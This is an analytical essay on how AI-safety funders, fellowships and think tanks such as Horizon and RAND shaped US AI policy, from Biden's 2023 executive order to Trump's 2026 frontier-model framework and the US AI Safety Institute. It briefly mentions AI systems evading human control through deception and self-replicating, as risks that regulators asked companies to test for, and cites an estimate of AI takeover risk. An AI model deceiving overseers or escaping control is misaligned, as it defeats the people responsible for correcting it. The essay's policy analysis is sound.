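In October 2023, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The programme had somewhat more than a dozen AI fellows, so "took over" was strong language, but they were well placed. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer was relying on Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young to help him prepare AI legislation, and each of the three senators had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license developers of advanced AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Current and former fellows were also working for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. Photographs showed at least two of them inside a Senate meeting with technology executives that was closed to the press.

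The article also described Open Philanthropy's financial and personal ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. A senior Open Philanthropy staff member sat on Anthropic's board, and Open Philanthropy's former chief executive was married to Anthropic's president. In their replies, Horizon and Open Philanthropy disputed the article's interpretation of the placements and ties, but not that they existed.

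Some critics, including Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that lawmakers would neglect the bias, misinformation and loss of privacy that existing systems already cause. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had co-written the Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, said Congress might deal with AI only once before moving on, so whatever went into that attempt would crowd out the rest. The worry is reasonable, since Congress passes few technology laws, but it assumes that the two sets of concerns compete for lawmakers' attention, which a spokesman for RAND denied.

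Others worried about conflicts of interest. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, said fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has a policy interest. He described the arrangement as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress". Raji thought licensing, which some experts funded by Open Philanthropy supported, would protect the leading companies from competition.

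Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, replied that rules aimed at the most capable models would burden the richest companies and spare start-ups. He called the idea that money motivated the funder or its grantees "misguided", and Moskovitz promised to give any profit from Anthropic to charity. OpenAI's chief executive had urged Congress to adopt licensing, while one of Anthropic's founders opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". This disagreement makes it less likely that the companies shared a commercial plan, though it does not remove the conflict of interest.

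Zwetsloot said that Horizon pursued no policy goals, did not select people for their views on long-term risk and did not steer them to particular offices. But Politico found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy wrote that the programme was open to people who shared its concern with global catastrophes. Open Philanthropy also wrote that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. By the time Politico's article appeared, Horizon's page about the fellowship no longer had that language. So the programme began by looking for people with a certain interest, not by requiring a certain opinion, though the two often go together.

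### What Politico inferred

The article also said that fellows "appear to be taking direct roles in writing AI bills". Its main support was an Open Philanthropy web page that said fellows would be involved in "drafting legislation". That phrase comes from a general description of what congressional fellows do, in the 2021 call for applications. The call was written before any of the fellows had started, so it can't show what they later wrote.

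Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether his fellow was working on the licensing plan. Heinrich's spokesperson said that senior aides always supervised his fellow, and Young's said that his fellow had only a limited role in AI policy. A Senate Commerce Committee aide said that its fellow, whom the committee had since hired, had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, a law that funds semiconductors and research. The offices had good reason to play down the fellows' role, so their answers are also weak evidence.

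One would expect to find Horizon fellows in offices writing AI bills whether or not the fellows influenced the bills, because offices choose their fellows and those about to write an AI bill have more use for an AI specialist. Heinrich, Rounds and Young would probably have attracted fellows because of the work Schumer had given them.

The clearest case of advocacy in the article involved Jeff Alstott, a researcher at RAND, rather than a Horizon fellow. In April 2023 he sent allies a detailed licensing proposal that he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He asked them to keep it "off the public internet". RAND confirmed the email and said that the proposal was not yet final. For the Horizon fellows, only their placements are on record, not any policy they proposed or whom they proposed it to.

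### The fellows whom technology companies helped to fund

Two months later a second Politico article, *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023), reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for six AI fellows in the Senate through the AAAS. This programme fitted Stretton's complaint rather better. The companies supplied about 35 percent of the money, and foundations, nonprofits and individuals gave the rest.

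Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising both Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI, had suggested the scheme to the head of the AAAS over dinner that July. He argued that the next regular class would not start until September 2024, by which time Congress might already have legislated. The AAAS started the scheme within about two months. Mundie asked for money from friends who ran technology companies, and said that nobody at the companies had prompted him. According to Akin Gump's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023), the fellows had worked in universities, federal agencies and technology companies, including Microsoft, Meta and Google. They joined the Senate Banking Committee and the offices of five senators, including Heinrich and Rounds, who already had Horizon fellows. The AAAS said that the companies had no say in who was chosen or where they went,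 and Horizon says much the same of its own donors.

Horizon gave the AAAS scheme $150,000 from what Zwetsloot called "leftover general funds". It may have wanted expertise in Congress whoever supplied it, or it may have wanted to extend its own reach. Either way, the funding makes the two networks harder to separate. If a bill from Heinrich's office had favoured the industry or emphasised catastrophic risk, an outsider could not have told which fellow, if either, was responsible.

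Outside pay for congressional staff was common. The AAAS placed more than 270 other scientists and engineers in Congress and federal agencies that year, mostly with money from the federal government, science foundations and nonprofits. TechCongress had sent nearly 100 people to Congress since 2016. It started with money from a co-founder of LinkedIn but later stopped taking corporate funds. Its founder considered it a "red flag" if applicants wanted to work only on AI. Google and Facebook were named sponsors of two fellows at the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation.

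Unlike the AAAS scheme, Horizon depended heavily on one couple, who had strong views about one of the subjects its fellows worked on. The companies that helped fund the AAAS scheme had a more direct financial interest in the rules, but they paid for only about a third of six salaries. I don't think Horizon was the worse conflict of interest, but it did concentrate influence more.

Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a right-leaning think tank, told Bordelon that fellows usually leave within a year or two, so Congress never builds up lasting knowledge. His complaint applied to all of these programmes. Zwetsloot largely agreed, and hoped that fellowships would one day be unnecessary.

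### What the fellows changed in 2024

There is very little evidence that Horizon fellows influenced federal AI policy in 2024. Three of the four senators behind the Senate's May 2024 AI roadmap had hosted fellows the year before, but neither Politico's reporting nor later coverage identifies a passage that a fellow wrote or a decision that a fellow changed, in the roadmap or in the federal measures of 2024.

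Asked for highlights at the end of 2023, Zwetsloot gave one concrete result, which was unrelated to AI. A fellow had helped run the health department's programme of free Covid tests and masks, in a new office that might have struggled to find staff. He also mentioned fellows who worked on auditing AI tools for equity and on technology infrastructure in Africa, which doesn't suggest an exclusive focus on extinction risk. He expected most of the benefits to be "nebulous and long-term", and to come from having people around who could answer policymakers' questions.

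The closest thing to a record of fellows influencing policy involves export controls on advanced computer chips, which many effective altruists support. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members and donors regard AI as a leading danger. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* cites two relevant profiles that Horizon had published itself. One fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee had done work "supporting export controls", and another had researched them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that runs them. Both got offers to stay in government. The profiles are good evidence of what the fellows worked on, but export controls also had plenty of support among people who worry about China and have no interest in effective altruism.

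The Examiner also pointed to the GAIN AI Act, which Republican Senator Jim Banks introduced in August 2025 to give American customers priority in buying top chips. The Senate included the act in its version of the annual defence bill. Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow, but his office did not answer when the paper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the act. The headline says that Horizon "secured influence", but the article's only evidence of this for the GAIN AI Act is the fellow's placement with Banks.

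Horizon fellows say little publicly about their influence, partly because a senator puts his name on a bill while the aide who drafted it normally stays anonymous. A fellow who claimed credit would embarrass the office and confirm the critics' suspicions. Horizon would struggle to prove its influence even if it had a great deal, and it has good reason not to try, since it says it has no policy goals. The fellows may have mattered a lot in 2024, by improving a question at a hearing or catching a bad clause in a bill, but their offices might have done much the same with other aides.

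### How low visibility became a liability

Horizon openly listed its fellows and their hosts on its website, and Politico took several of its facts from there. But few people had looked, and an arrangement seems deliberately hidden when readers first learn of it from an investigation. Venkatasubramanian called it "all kind of hidden". David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought that paying fellows through Horizon suggested an attempt to mask their ties to Open Philanthropy, and wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from".

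Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on fellows since the first grant, because the number was "in flux". Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked what share of Horizon's money still came from its first funder. A month later, he told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes. That is a sensible rule, but readers can't judge how effective it is without knowing how much one donor gives. Publishing the funding figures from the start would have done Horizon little harm, and they came out anyway.

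As the politics changed, critics used the same facts to make a different accusation. In 2023 they mostly said that Horizon's network was too close to AI companies. By late 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, was arguing that wealthy donors had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. Fortune (2025) reported that he relied on work by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has traced money for hundreds of groups that favour strict rules to a small circle of donors, including Moskovitz. The Examiner's article on Horizon reused Stretton's 2023 quotation about the industry and its staffers in a story about fellows who supposedly wanted to restrict what chipmakers could sell. The two accusations are hard to reconcile, but neither was easy to refute because so little was on record about what the fellows did. Horizon's standard answer, that hosts direct the work, gave people little to check.

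The attacks continued into 2026. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes the administration's campaign attacking the movement for promoting AI "doom". Critics called the campaign a distraction from growing public concern about AI.

### Horizon under the Trump administration

Horizon does not seem to have lost its hosts over any of this. The Examiner counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, as well as fellows at the Defense and Commerce departments, the White House and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. A source close to Horizon told the paper that fellows held a wide range of views, and some had published essays against the apocalyptic arguments and heavy regulation. In early 2026 the Horizon Institute for Public Service said in a job advertisement that it was training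 and placing 35 more fellows that year, its largest cohort yet.

By July 2026 Horizon listed alumni at the State Department, the Department of War (as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department) and the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology. It was also recruiting for a new scheme, which Ogar (2026) describes in *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)*. The scheme places people with relevant experience in executive branch offices to work on AI security "as soon as possible". Salaries start at $170,000, or $250,000 for senior fellows. In 2023 Zwetsloot warned against paying so much that a programme attracts people who would never accept a government salary afterwards. The new scheme is meant to fill urgent gaps rather than start careers, but his warning still seems to apply.

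Horizon would probably not recruit on this scale if the executive branch refused to take its fellows. But the evidence comes from Horizon's own notices, which do not include how many fellows have joined agencies since January 2025 or what they do there. Although the programme still has a presence in Washington, the notices do not show whether its fellows have preserved any particular policy.

Demand for fellows is unlikely to run out soon. In October 2026, no member of the House appeared to employ anyone to work solely on AI, according to *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* (Irwin, 2026). Moran, a Texas Republican who has introduced a bill on reporting AI incidents, was about to hire the first. Committee staff hold most of the technical knowledge in Congress, and the majority party chooses most of them. Before the November midterms, Irwin noted that Democrats would choose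 most House committee staff in 2027 if Republicans lost the House, as expected.

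## The Biden executive order and the federal measures of 2024

The executive order on AI that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 is a better test of the inside-government strategy than the work of Horizon fellows. RAND acknowledged helping with the draft, while nobody outside government can identify a clause that a Horizon fellow wrote. The order, which lasted just under fifteen months, was the first federal rule to require companies to tell the US government when they were training a very large AI model.

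### What companies had to report

Biden based these duties on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets presidents direct private industry, and demand information from it, for national defence. GZERO Media's *Biden plays big brother for AI* describes the act as a sweeping set of powers that Biden believed would cover the most powerful models. Critics thought it a stretch to apply a law about defence supplies to chatbots, but the order ended before any court ruled on the question.

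The White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) applied these duties to "dual-use foundation models". These are broadly trained models that have at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and are good, or could easily be made good, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. The definition gives three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception, which had been a fringe worry in Washington a year earlier.

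Any company that was developing such a model, or intended to, had to keep the Commerce Department informed about:

- its current and planned training runs, and how it protected them against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights (the trained parameters, which anyone who steals them can run), and how the company guarded them;
- the results of its red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do dangerous things, and what it had done in response.

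The standards agency NIST was to write guidance on the tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. A company that had run no such tests apparently did not have to report any results. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

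None of these measures required a company to get permission before releasing a model. Under the order, a company could report that its model gave bioterrorists competent help and still release it the next day.

### Which models crossed the threshold

Nobody can tell in advance how dangerous a model will be, so the order used the amount of computation in training as a proxy. Until Commerce set its own conditions, the duties applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

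For an ordinary language model, a standard estimate of that number is 6 × parameters × training tokens, where tokens are the fragments of words that the model reads. Each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model processes a token. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

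6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

That is 38 percent of the threshold, so one of the largest models of 2024 fell well below it. Meta would have needed to train a model of that size on about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶. Outside estimates for GPT-4 are lower still, at around 2 × 10²⁵. The threshold was meant for the next generation of models, which made it easy for the industry to accept. In 2024, the duty to report plans mattered more than the duty to report finished models.

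The order set a threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than its general threshold. ESM3, a protein model that the start-up EvolutionaryScale announced in June 2024, exceeded this lower threshold, using about 10²⁴ operations in training.

For clusters, the threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second in one data centre. Reaching it would take between 50,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days. Real training runs use perhaps 40 percent of the maximum, so the same number of operations would more realistically take a month.

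A threshold like this is easy to check and hard to dispute, but it measures the size of a training run rather than the danger of the model. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training. From September 2024, when OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model, they also improved results by letting models compute for longer when answering, which a count of training operations misses. The order allowed for such changes by requiring Commerce to update the conditions regularly.

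### RAND's part in the drafting

Six weeks before Biden signed the order, RAND researcher Jeff Alstott told a Senate subcommittee that security rules could start at the same threshold, 10²⁶ operations, which he described as "several times larger than any AI system made before" (Alstott, 2023, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*). He had privately sent allies a licensing proposal that April. Before RAND, he had worked on technology at the White House and the National Security Council, so he knew the offices that would write an order.

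In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had played a key role in drafting the executive order. The fullest later account of that report comes from a critic, Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), who wrote to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, in September 2024 to demand documents. According to Cruz's letter, Matheny had acknowledged a few days before Biden signed the order that RAND had helped with it. Politico had found that Alstott and colleagues supplied "substantial" written drafts, especially for section 4, which contains the reporting duties. A RAND spokesperson described the work more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions.

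These accounts differ less than they seem to. A group that first recommends a clause and supplies draft wording has had real influence, whatever it calls the work. An AI researcher quoted in Politico, and again in Liberty Nation, thought that being the "initial recommender" turned technical assistance into an "influence operation". DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) includes RAND's answer that it conducts research on critical topics and shares it with policymakers, which is accurate but leaves out the drafting. The same article overstates RAND's role by claiming, without evidence, that RAND drafted the final documents.

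Cruz also claimed that the order adopted all six recommendations in Alstott's testimony. The order covers most of the same subjects, but its provisions are much weaker than what Alstott recommended.

| What Alstott proposed | What Biden ordered |
|---|---|
| Owners of clusters with more than 10,000 advanced chips report them, secure them, and check who is running any very large computation | Owners report clusters, from a threshold five to ten times higher; Commerce proposes rules for cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models |
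| Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations must keep them secure | Developers describe their security to the government |
| Independent reviews before and during training and before release, with unsafe models held back | Developers send in their own test results; officials get no power to hold a model back |
| A safe harbour where companies and agencies can share safety problems | No equivalent for developers of frontier models |
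| DNA suppliers must check their customers and screen orders for dangerous sequences | Laboratories with federal funding must buy from suppliers that follow a screening framework |

White House officials seem to have taken RAND's topics and one of its numbers, but left out nearly everything that would have restricted companies. Perhaps this was because the Defense Production Act is a better basis for collecting information than for forbidding releases, or perhaps they didn't want to forbid releases. The testimony doesn't prove that the number came from RAND. Anyone looking for a round figure a little above every existing model would have arrived at 10²⁶, and Alstott may already have been discussing it with the people who wrote the order.

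The accusation also concerned money. VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* repeated Politico's finding that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year. But Open Philanthropy made the larger of its two gifts in the same month that Biden signed the order, so that gift is unlikely to have paid for much of the drafting. The smaller grant, made in April, is more relevant. As Cruz pointed out, Matheny also sat on the board of Horizon, a fellowship programme, and on the trust that helps oversee Anthropic, a company that the order would regulate. These links explain how RAND came to care about the subject, but nobody has produced evidence that Open Philanthropy or Anthropic chose any of the order's wording.

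That is still an unusually good record for this field, with a dated public proposal, an acknowledgement from the group itself and a text to compare them with.

### What agencies did with the order in 2024

The Commerce Department sent its first mandatory questions to leading AI developers in January 2024 through the Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls. The answers were confidential, so there is no public evidence of what the companies disclosed or whether any official acted on it.

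In September the bureau proposed to turn this one-off survey into a permanent rule. Every quarter, companies would have had to declare whether they had carried out a training run above 10²⁶ operations or had a cluster above the computing threshold, or planned either within six months. Those that said yes would have had 30 days to answer the bureau's questions. The bureau expected the rule to affect at most 15 companies. It took comments until October and had not issued a final rule when Biden left office. A companion rule for cloud companies, proposed in January 2024, was not final by then either. It would have made them verify foreign customers and report any who trained large models, and it built on an order Trump had signed on his last full day in office in January 2021. Both rules trace indirectly to RAND's recommendations, because Biden's order required them. No public record shows that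 a safety group shaped the rules' details.

The budget office's memo of March 2024, M-24-10, covered the government's own use of AI. Center for American Progress' *The White House*, a chapter of a report by a left-leaning think tank, explains that the memo listed 28 uses of AI that officials should presume affect people's safety or rights. For those uses, agencies had to assess the likely impact, test the system in real conditions, monitor it and keep a human involved in decisions. The memo affected companies only as suppliers to the government. It addressed problems such as biased hiring software, which also concerned the researchers who had complained that Horizon's network was crowding them out, and there is no sign that catastrophic risk groups helped shape it. At least in the executive branch, then, attention to catastrophic risk had not displaced attention to these other harms.

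Biden's national security memorandum of 24 October 2024 dealt more directly with frontier models. It directed the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to protect American developers from foreign spies. It made the US AI Safety Institute the main point of contact for companies on testing, and directed it to try to test at least two frontier models before release within 180 days. Other agencies were to run classified tests for cyber and nuclear dangers. An accompanying framework forbade certain uses, such as taking humans out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. These instructions bound agencies, but companies could still decline to be tested. The best-known link to the safety field is Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, who had come from CSET, though his career is not evidence that CSET wrote the memorandum.

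Export controls bound companies much more tightly than the other measures on this list. The government had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and it tightened the rules again in December 2024. In its last week the administration issued a far broader rule on "AI diffusion", which divided countries into three groups and limited how many chips most of them could buy. The rule also required a licence to export the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so that threshold now appeared in a second body of law. Nvidia protested loudly. Think tanks funded by Open Philanthropy had written a great deal about chips, and Horizon fellows had worked on these controls, but it is impossible to separate their influence from that of the China hawks.

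### What survived 20 January 2025

Trump had campaigned on a promise to "repeal Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation", and he revoked it within hours of taking office. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies the revoking order as Executive Order 14148, which cancelled many of Biden's orders at once. Three days later, a second order told officials to find and undo any actions taken under Biden's AI order that hindered American dominance.

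The reporting duties ended with the order. Commerce had only proposed its rule, not finalized it, and dropped it without having to explain why. The diffusion rule outlived the order because it rested on export control law. In May, two days before companies had to comply, Commerce announced that it would withdraw that rule too. The older restrictions on selling chips to China remained, though Trump later allowed Nvidia to sell some chips that they had blocked.

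Other measures returned under new names. In April 2025 the budget office replaced its memo with one that kept chief AI officers, lists of each agency's AI uses, and minimum precautions for "high-impact" uses. A 2022 law required those lists, so the office could not have abolished them on its own. In July the White House published an AI Action Plan, which the House Science Committee (2026) describes as based on innovation, infrastructure and international security. The plan called for the renamed safety institute to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and for federally funded laboratories to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. The DNA proposal was close to what Biden had ordered and similar in spirit to what Alstott had proposed.

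### Federal oversight in late 2026

By early December 2026, no general federal rule required a company to report a training run or submit a model for testing. But the government was more involved in the release of frontier models than it had ever been under Biden.

The change began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. In May the renamed institute signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release (Digital Policy Alert, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*). Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* describes these as a broader version of the Biden administration's voluntary arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Trump was also due to sign an executive order on frontier models that month, but he withdrew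 it hours before the ceremony because he worried it might slow American companies down. According to Just Security, the draft gave the government up to 90 days to examine a new model. The version he signed on 2 June cut this to 30.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, works quite differently from Biden's order. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their cyber abilities. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, which the developer and the government choose together. Officials can use the model itself, whereas Biden's officials received the company's own test results. But the order covers only hacking,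 and omits biological weapons, self-replication and escape from human control, which companies had to address under Biden. The Congressional Research Service sees a shift from AI safety to AI security.

Participation is voluntary, and under a clause added after the May draft, the order provides no authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. Just Security notes that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system this way without a statute, and that the order does not invoke one.

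Ten days later, the Commerce Department used an existing statute to apply export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) called the result a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Fable 5, and in practice the public lost access too. Later that month, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration cleared it for general release. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the scheme is "voluntary" in name only, and that Biden's rules on AI and cloud companies were small by comparison. The think tank is Democratic and critical of Trump, but the events are hard to read any other way, since a developer that has watched the government pull a competitor's product from the market will not treat the next request as optional.

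The details of how the framework works are still secret. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on 3 August that it was complete. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that the companies at a White House meeting that week agreed to it, but found that much of the industry did not know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were. More than two months later, Conner (2026) was still asking the same questions in *The Many Open Questions*. There is no trace of any safety group taking part alongside the companies.

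### How the ratchet argument fares

The reporting duties, Trevor Levin's example of a ratchet, proved very easy to reverse and left little for a later government to expand. Biden had relied on an existing legal power in the Defense Production Act, and the office that used it had run one survey and proposed one rule. The repeal would save the companies some paperwork.

The record only partly supports the view that the groups should have insisted on statutes. The lists of agency AI uses had a statute behind them and survived, but the diffusion rule had one too and lasted four months. Chip controls on China and DNA screening continued because people in the new administration wanted them for their own reasons. To survive, a measure seems to have needed either a specific command from Congress or support in the other party, and the reporting duties had neither.

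The evidence is mixed on whether the order made later steps easier. The Congressional Research Service finds that some of the tasks in Trump's 2026 order resemble those in Biden's, and officials in 2026 could build on testing relationships that began under Biden. The order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations also outlasted it. California legislators put the threshold into SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, and then into a 2025 law that he signed. Levin could fairly count that law as a later step that the order made easier, although it was a state measure rather than a federal one. In Washington, officials changed their minds because of Mythos, a model that could hack. Trump then gave the leading role to the National Security Agency, and his officials used export controls when they wanted to compel a company to act. Both would have been available without the 2023 order. Two years of company reports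 might have left officials less surprised by Mythos, but the order's repeal prevented them from collecting those reports.

Jason Green-Lowe, of the Center for AI Policy, blamed the decision to use an executive order. In an online discussion in 2025, he argued that such orders are by nature the work of one party, and that it was careless to push for one without any Republicans on record in support. He thought going around Congress annoyed the legislators whose votes the field would need later. It also achieved very little, in his view, because a company could report alarming test results and release the model anyway. He argued that the order would have reduced the danger much only if stronger laws had followed, and that a partisan order made those laws less likely.

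Cruz's letter is some evidence for this. In it, he describes the order as a scheme to censor conservatives, run by the people who had policed social media, and calls NIST's safety standards "woke". He hardly discusses engineered viruses or loss of control. Biden had made that reading easier by putting the frontier rules in the same document as his policies on civil rights, equity and trade unions. RAND could help write section 4 but had no say over the rest of the order, and Trump revoked all of it, including section 4.

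The person arguing with Green-Lowe replied that most people expected Congress to do nothing significant on AI any time soon, so if time was short, only the president could act. He also thought that the order had done some good while it lasted, because a company that must report bad results has a reason to avoid getting them, and because the order made it respectable to propose regulating training as well as products. The first benefit is plausible but can't be verified while the reports stay confidential.

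The reply is right about Congress, which passed no law on frontier models in 2023 or 2024. It is weaker as a defence of doing without Republicans, because at least one, Mitt Romney, was available. He was the senior Republican on the subcommittee that heard Alstott's testimony, and he later worked on a bill about extreme AI risks. The bill never passed, so his support would not have produced a law. It might have made the order slightly more awkward to repeal, though probably not for Trump, who had no great regard for Romney. RAND's own researchers recognised the risk of repeal in an April 2024 paper on generative AI, which Cruz's letter quotes. They warned that the order "could be overturned by a new president" and recommended that Congress consider something more permanent.

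Green-Lowe doubted that Republicans were firmly opposed. He said the Republican staff he met in 2025 were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risk and were mostly waiting to hear Trump's position. The events of 2026 fit his account quite well. They also suggest that Biden's order did real but not permanent partisan damage, and that a frightening product could undo it faster than lobbying.

Congress was still considering permanent rules at the end of 2026, and neither of the two bills described in Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* had become law. The proposed Great American Artificial Intelligence Act includes transparency duties, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems. The other bill would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about serious AI incidents.

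## The US AI Safety Institute

The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) lasted longer than the executive order that gave it most of its work. The Commerce Department announced the institute in November 2023. Three years later it was still testing AI models, though under its third name and with quite different official aims. Congress never passed a law to create it, which makes it a fair test of Trevor Levin's claim that a small office is worth having because a later government can expand it.

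### A testing office with no powers

In 2023 only the developers knew much about what their best models could do, and each tested its models differently. The institute was supposed to let the government assess the models itself. Its staff would devise tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, and run them on frontier models, ideally before release. They would also write guidance to help developers run such tests.

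The institute was part of NIST, an agency of scientists who work on measurement and write technical standards that companies mostly adopt by choice. NIST doesn't license AI models or fine their developers, so the institute could not demand a model, delay a release or make a company fix a problem that testers had found. It relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily. Another part of the Commerce Department ran the mandatory reporting requirements in Biden's executive order.

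Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the nonprofit Humane Intelligence and used to lead an ethics team at Twitter, thought NIST was a good home for the institute. She told VentureBeat in February 2024 that NIST's people were "sort of the adults in the room", and that as ordinary federal employees they were "not at the whims of whoever is in power". The second claim has not held up. But she was right to call the institute an "unfunded mandate", because an executive order can assign tasks but only Congress can fund them. Senators from both parties had asked for $10 million that January, and in March Chuck Schumer announced that NIST, whose whole budget was about $1.6 billion, would get "up to" that amount.

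Anthropic, whose models the institute would later test, had urged Congress in April 2023 to give NIST $15 million for work on measuring AI, 50 percent more than the institute got. This support suggests that the companies had little to fear from government testing, though it doesn't make the testing a bad idea. It also makes the credit harder to assign, since the safety groups and at least one leading company were asking for much the same thing.

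### Paul Christiano and his colleagues

The institute's first director was Elizabeth Kelly, a White House aide who had been a driving force behind the executive order. Its chief technology officer, Elham Tabassi, came from NIST. In April 2024 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, added five more leaders, including Paul Christiano as head of AI safety. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* lists all five.

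Christiano was one of the best-known researchers in the field. At OpenAI he had run the language model alignment team and pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. He then founded a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, whose testing team later became METR, an independent evaluator of frontier models. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people die at perhaps 10 to 20 percent. He had also been one of the trustees who help oversee Anthropic, but gave up that position to join the government.

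His job was to design and run tests of frontier models for abilities that worried national security officials, and to advise on how developers could reduce the risks. No one from the safety field is known to have got a more useful post in Washington that year. But he was the only one of the institute's seven leaders known mainly for work on catastrophic risk. Rob Reich, the senior adviser, for example, was a political philosopher from Stanford.

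There is no public evidence that a safety group lobbied for Christiano, and he may not have needed it. Hardly anyone outside the AI companies had tested a frontier model for dangerous abilities before release, and his organisation had done so for GPT-4. An official looking for someone to run such tests would have had very few candidates, and the safety field had spent years funding the work that qualified them. This was a kind of influence, but it worked more by supplying experts than by persuading officials, much as the Horizon fellowships were meant to.

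Joining the institute's consortium is very weak evidence of a group's influence. The consortium gave NIST outside technical advice. Any organisation could apply to join, and membership cost $1,000 a year. The consortium started in February 2024 with more than 200 members, according to a timeline by the EA Crux Project, a wiki about AI risk.

### The RAND grant and the reported staff revolt

In December 2023, before the institute had a director, leaders of the House Science Committee from both parties wrote to NIST about research grants it was planning in connection with the institute. They complained that the agency had been secretive and had not announced a competition for the grants. They were particularly concerned about a planned partnership with RAND. According to VentureBeat, they also warned that findings in AI safety research were "often self-referential" and had not improved through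 criticism from experts outside the field.

RAND had just helped to draft the executive order that gave NIST its new work, so a grant without open competition would have paid the think tank to carry out part of a task it had helped to write. NIST had some excuse, since the order set short deadlines and few organisations had relevant staff. But agencies usually find out whether qualified applicants are scarce by holding a competition, and skipping one invites suspicion. The complaint about quality was also reasonable, because the field published much of its research on its own websites and forums. Nine months later the committee approved a bill to make the institute permanent, so it was not hostile to the institute itself.

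The better-known dispute was over Christiano's appointment. In March 2024, before Commerce had announced it, VentureBeat reported that NIST was "facing an internal crisis". Staff and scientists had supposedly threatened to resign because they feared his links to effective altruism would compromise the agency's objectivity. One source said that Commerce had rushed him through the hiring process and that Raimondo had ordered his appointment.

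The story relied solely on two anonymous people "with direct knowledge of the situation". The article did not name any angry staff, give their number, or mention a letter or petition. It also did not make clear whether the two sources worked at NIST. They may have, since a reporter might leave that out to protect a source inside a small agency. The account would fit anything from a broad rebellion to two unhappy people describing their own plans. If anyone resigned, they did so quietly, and Raimondo announced the appointment about six weeks later.

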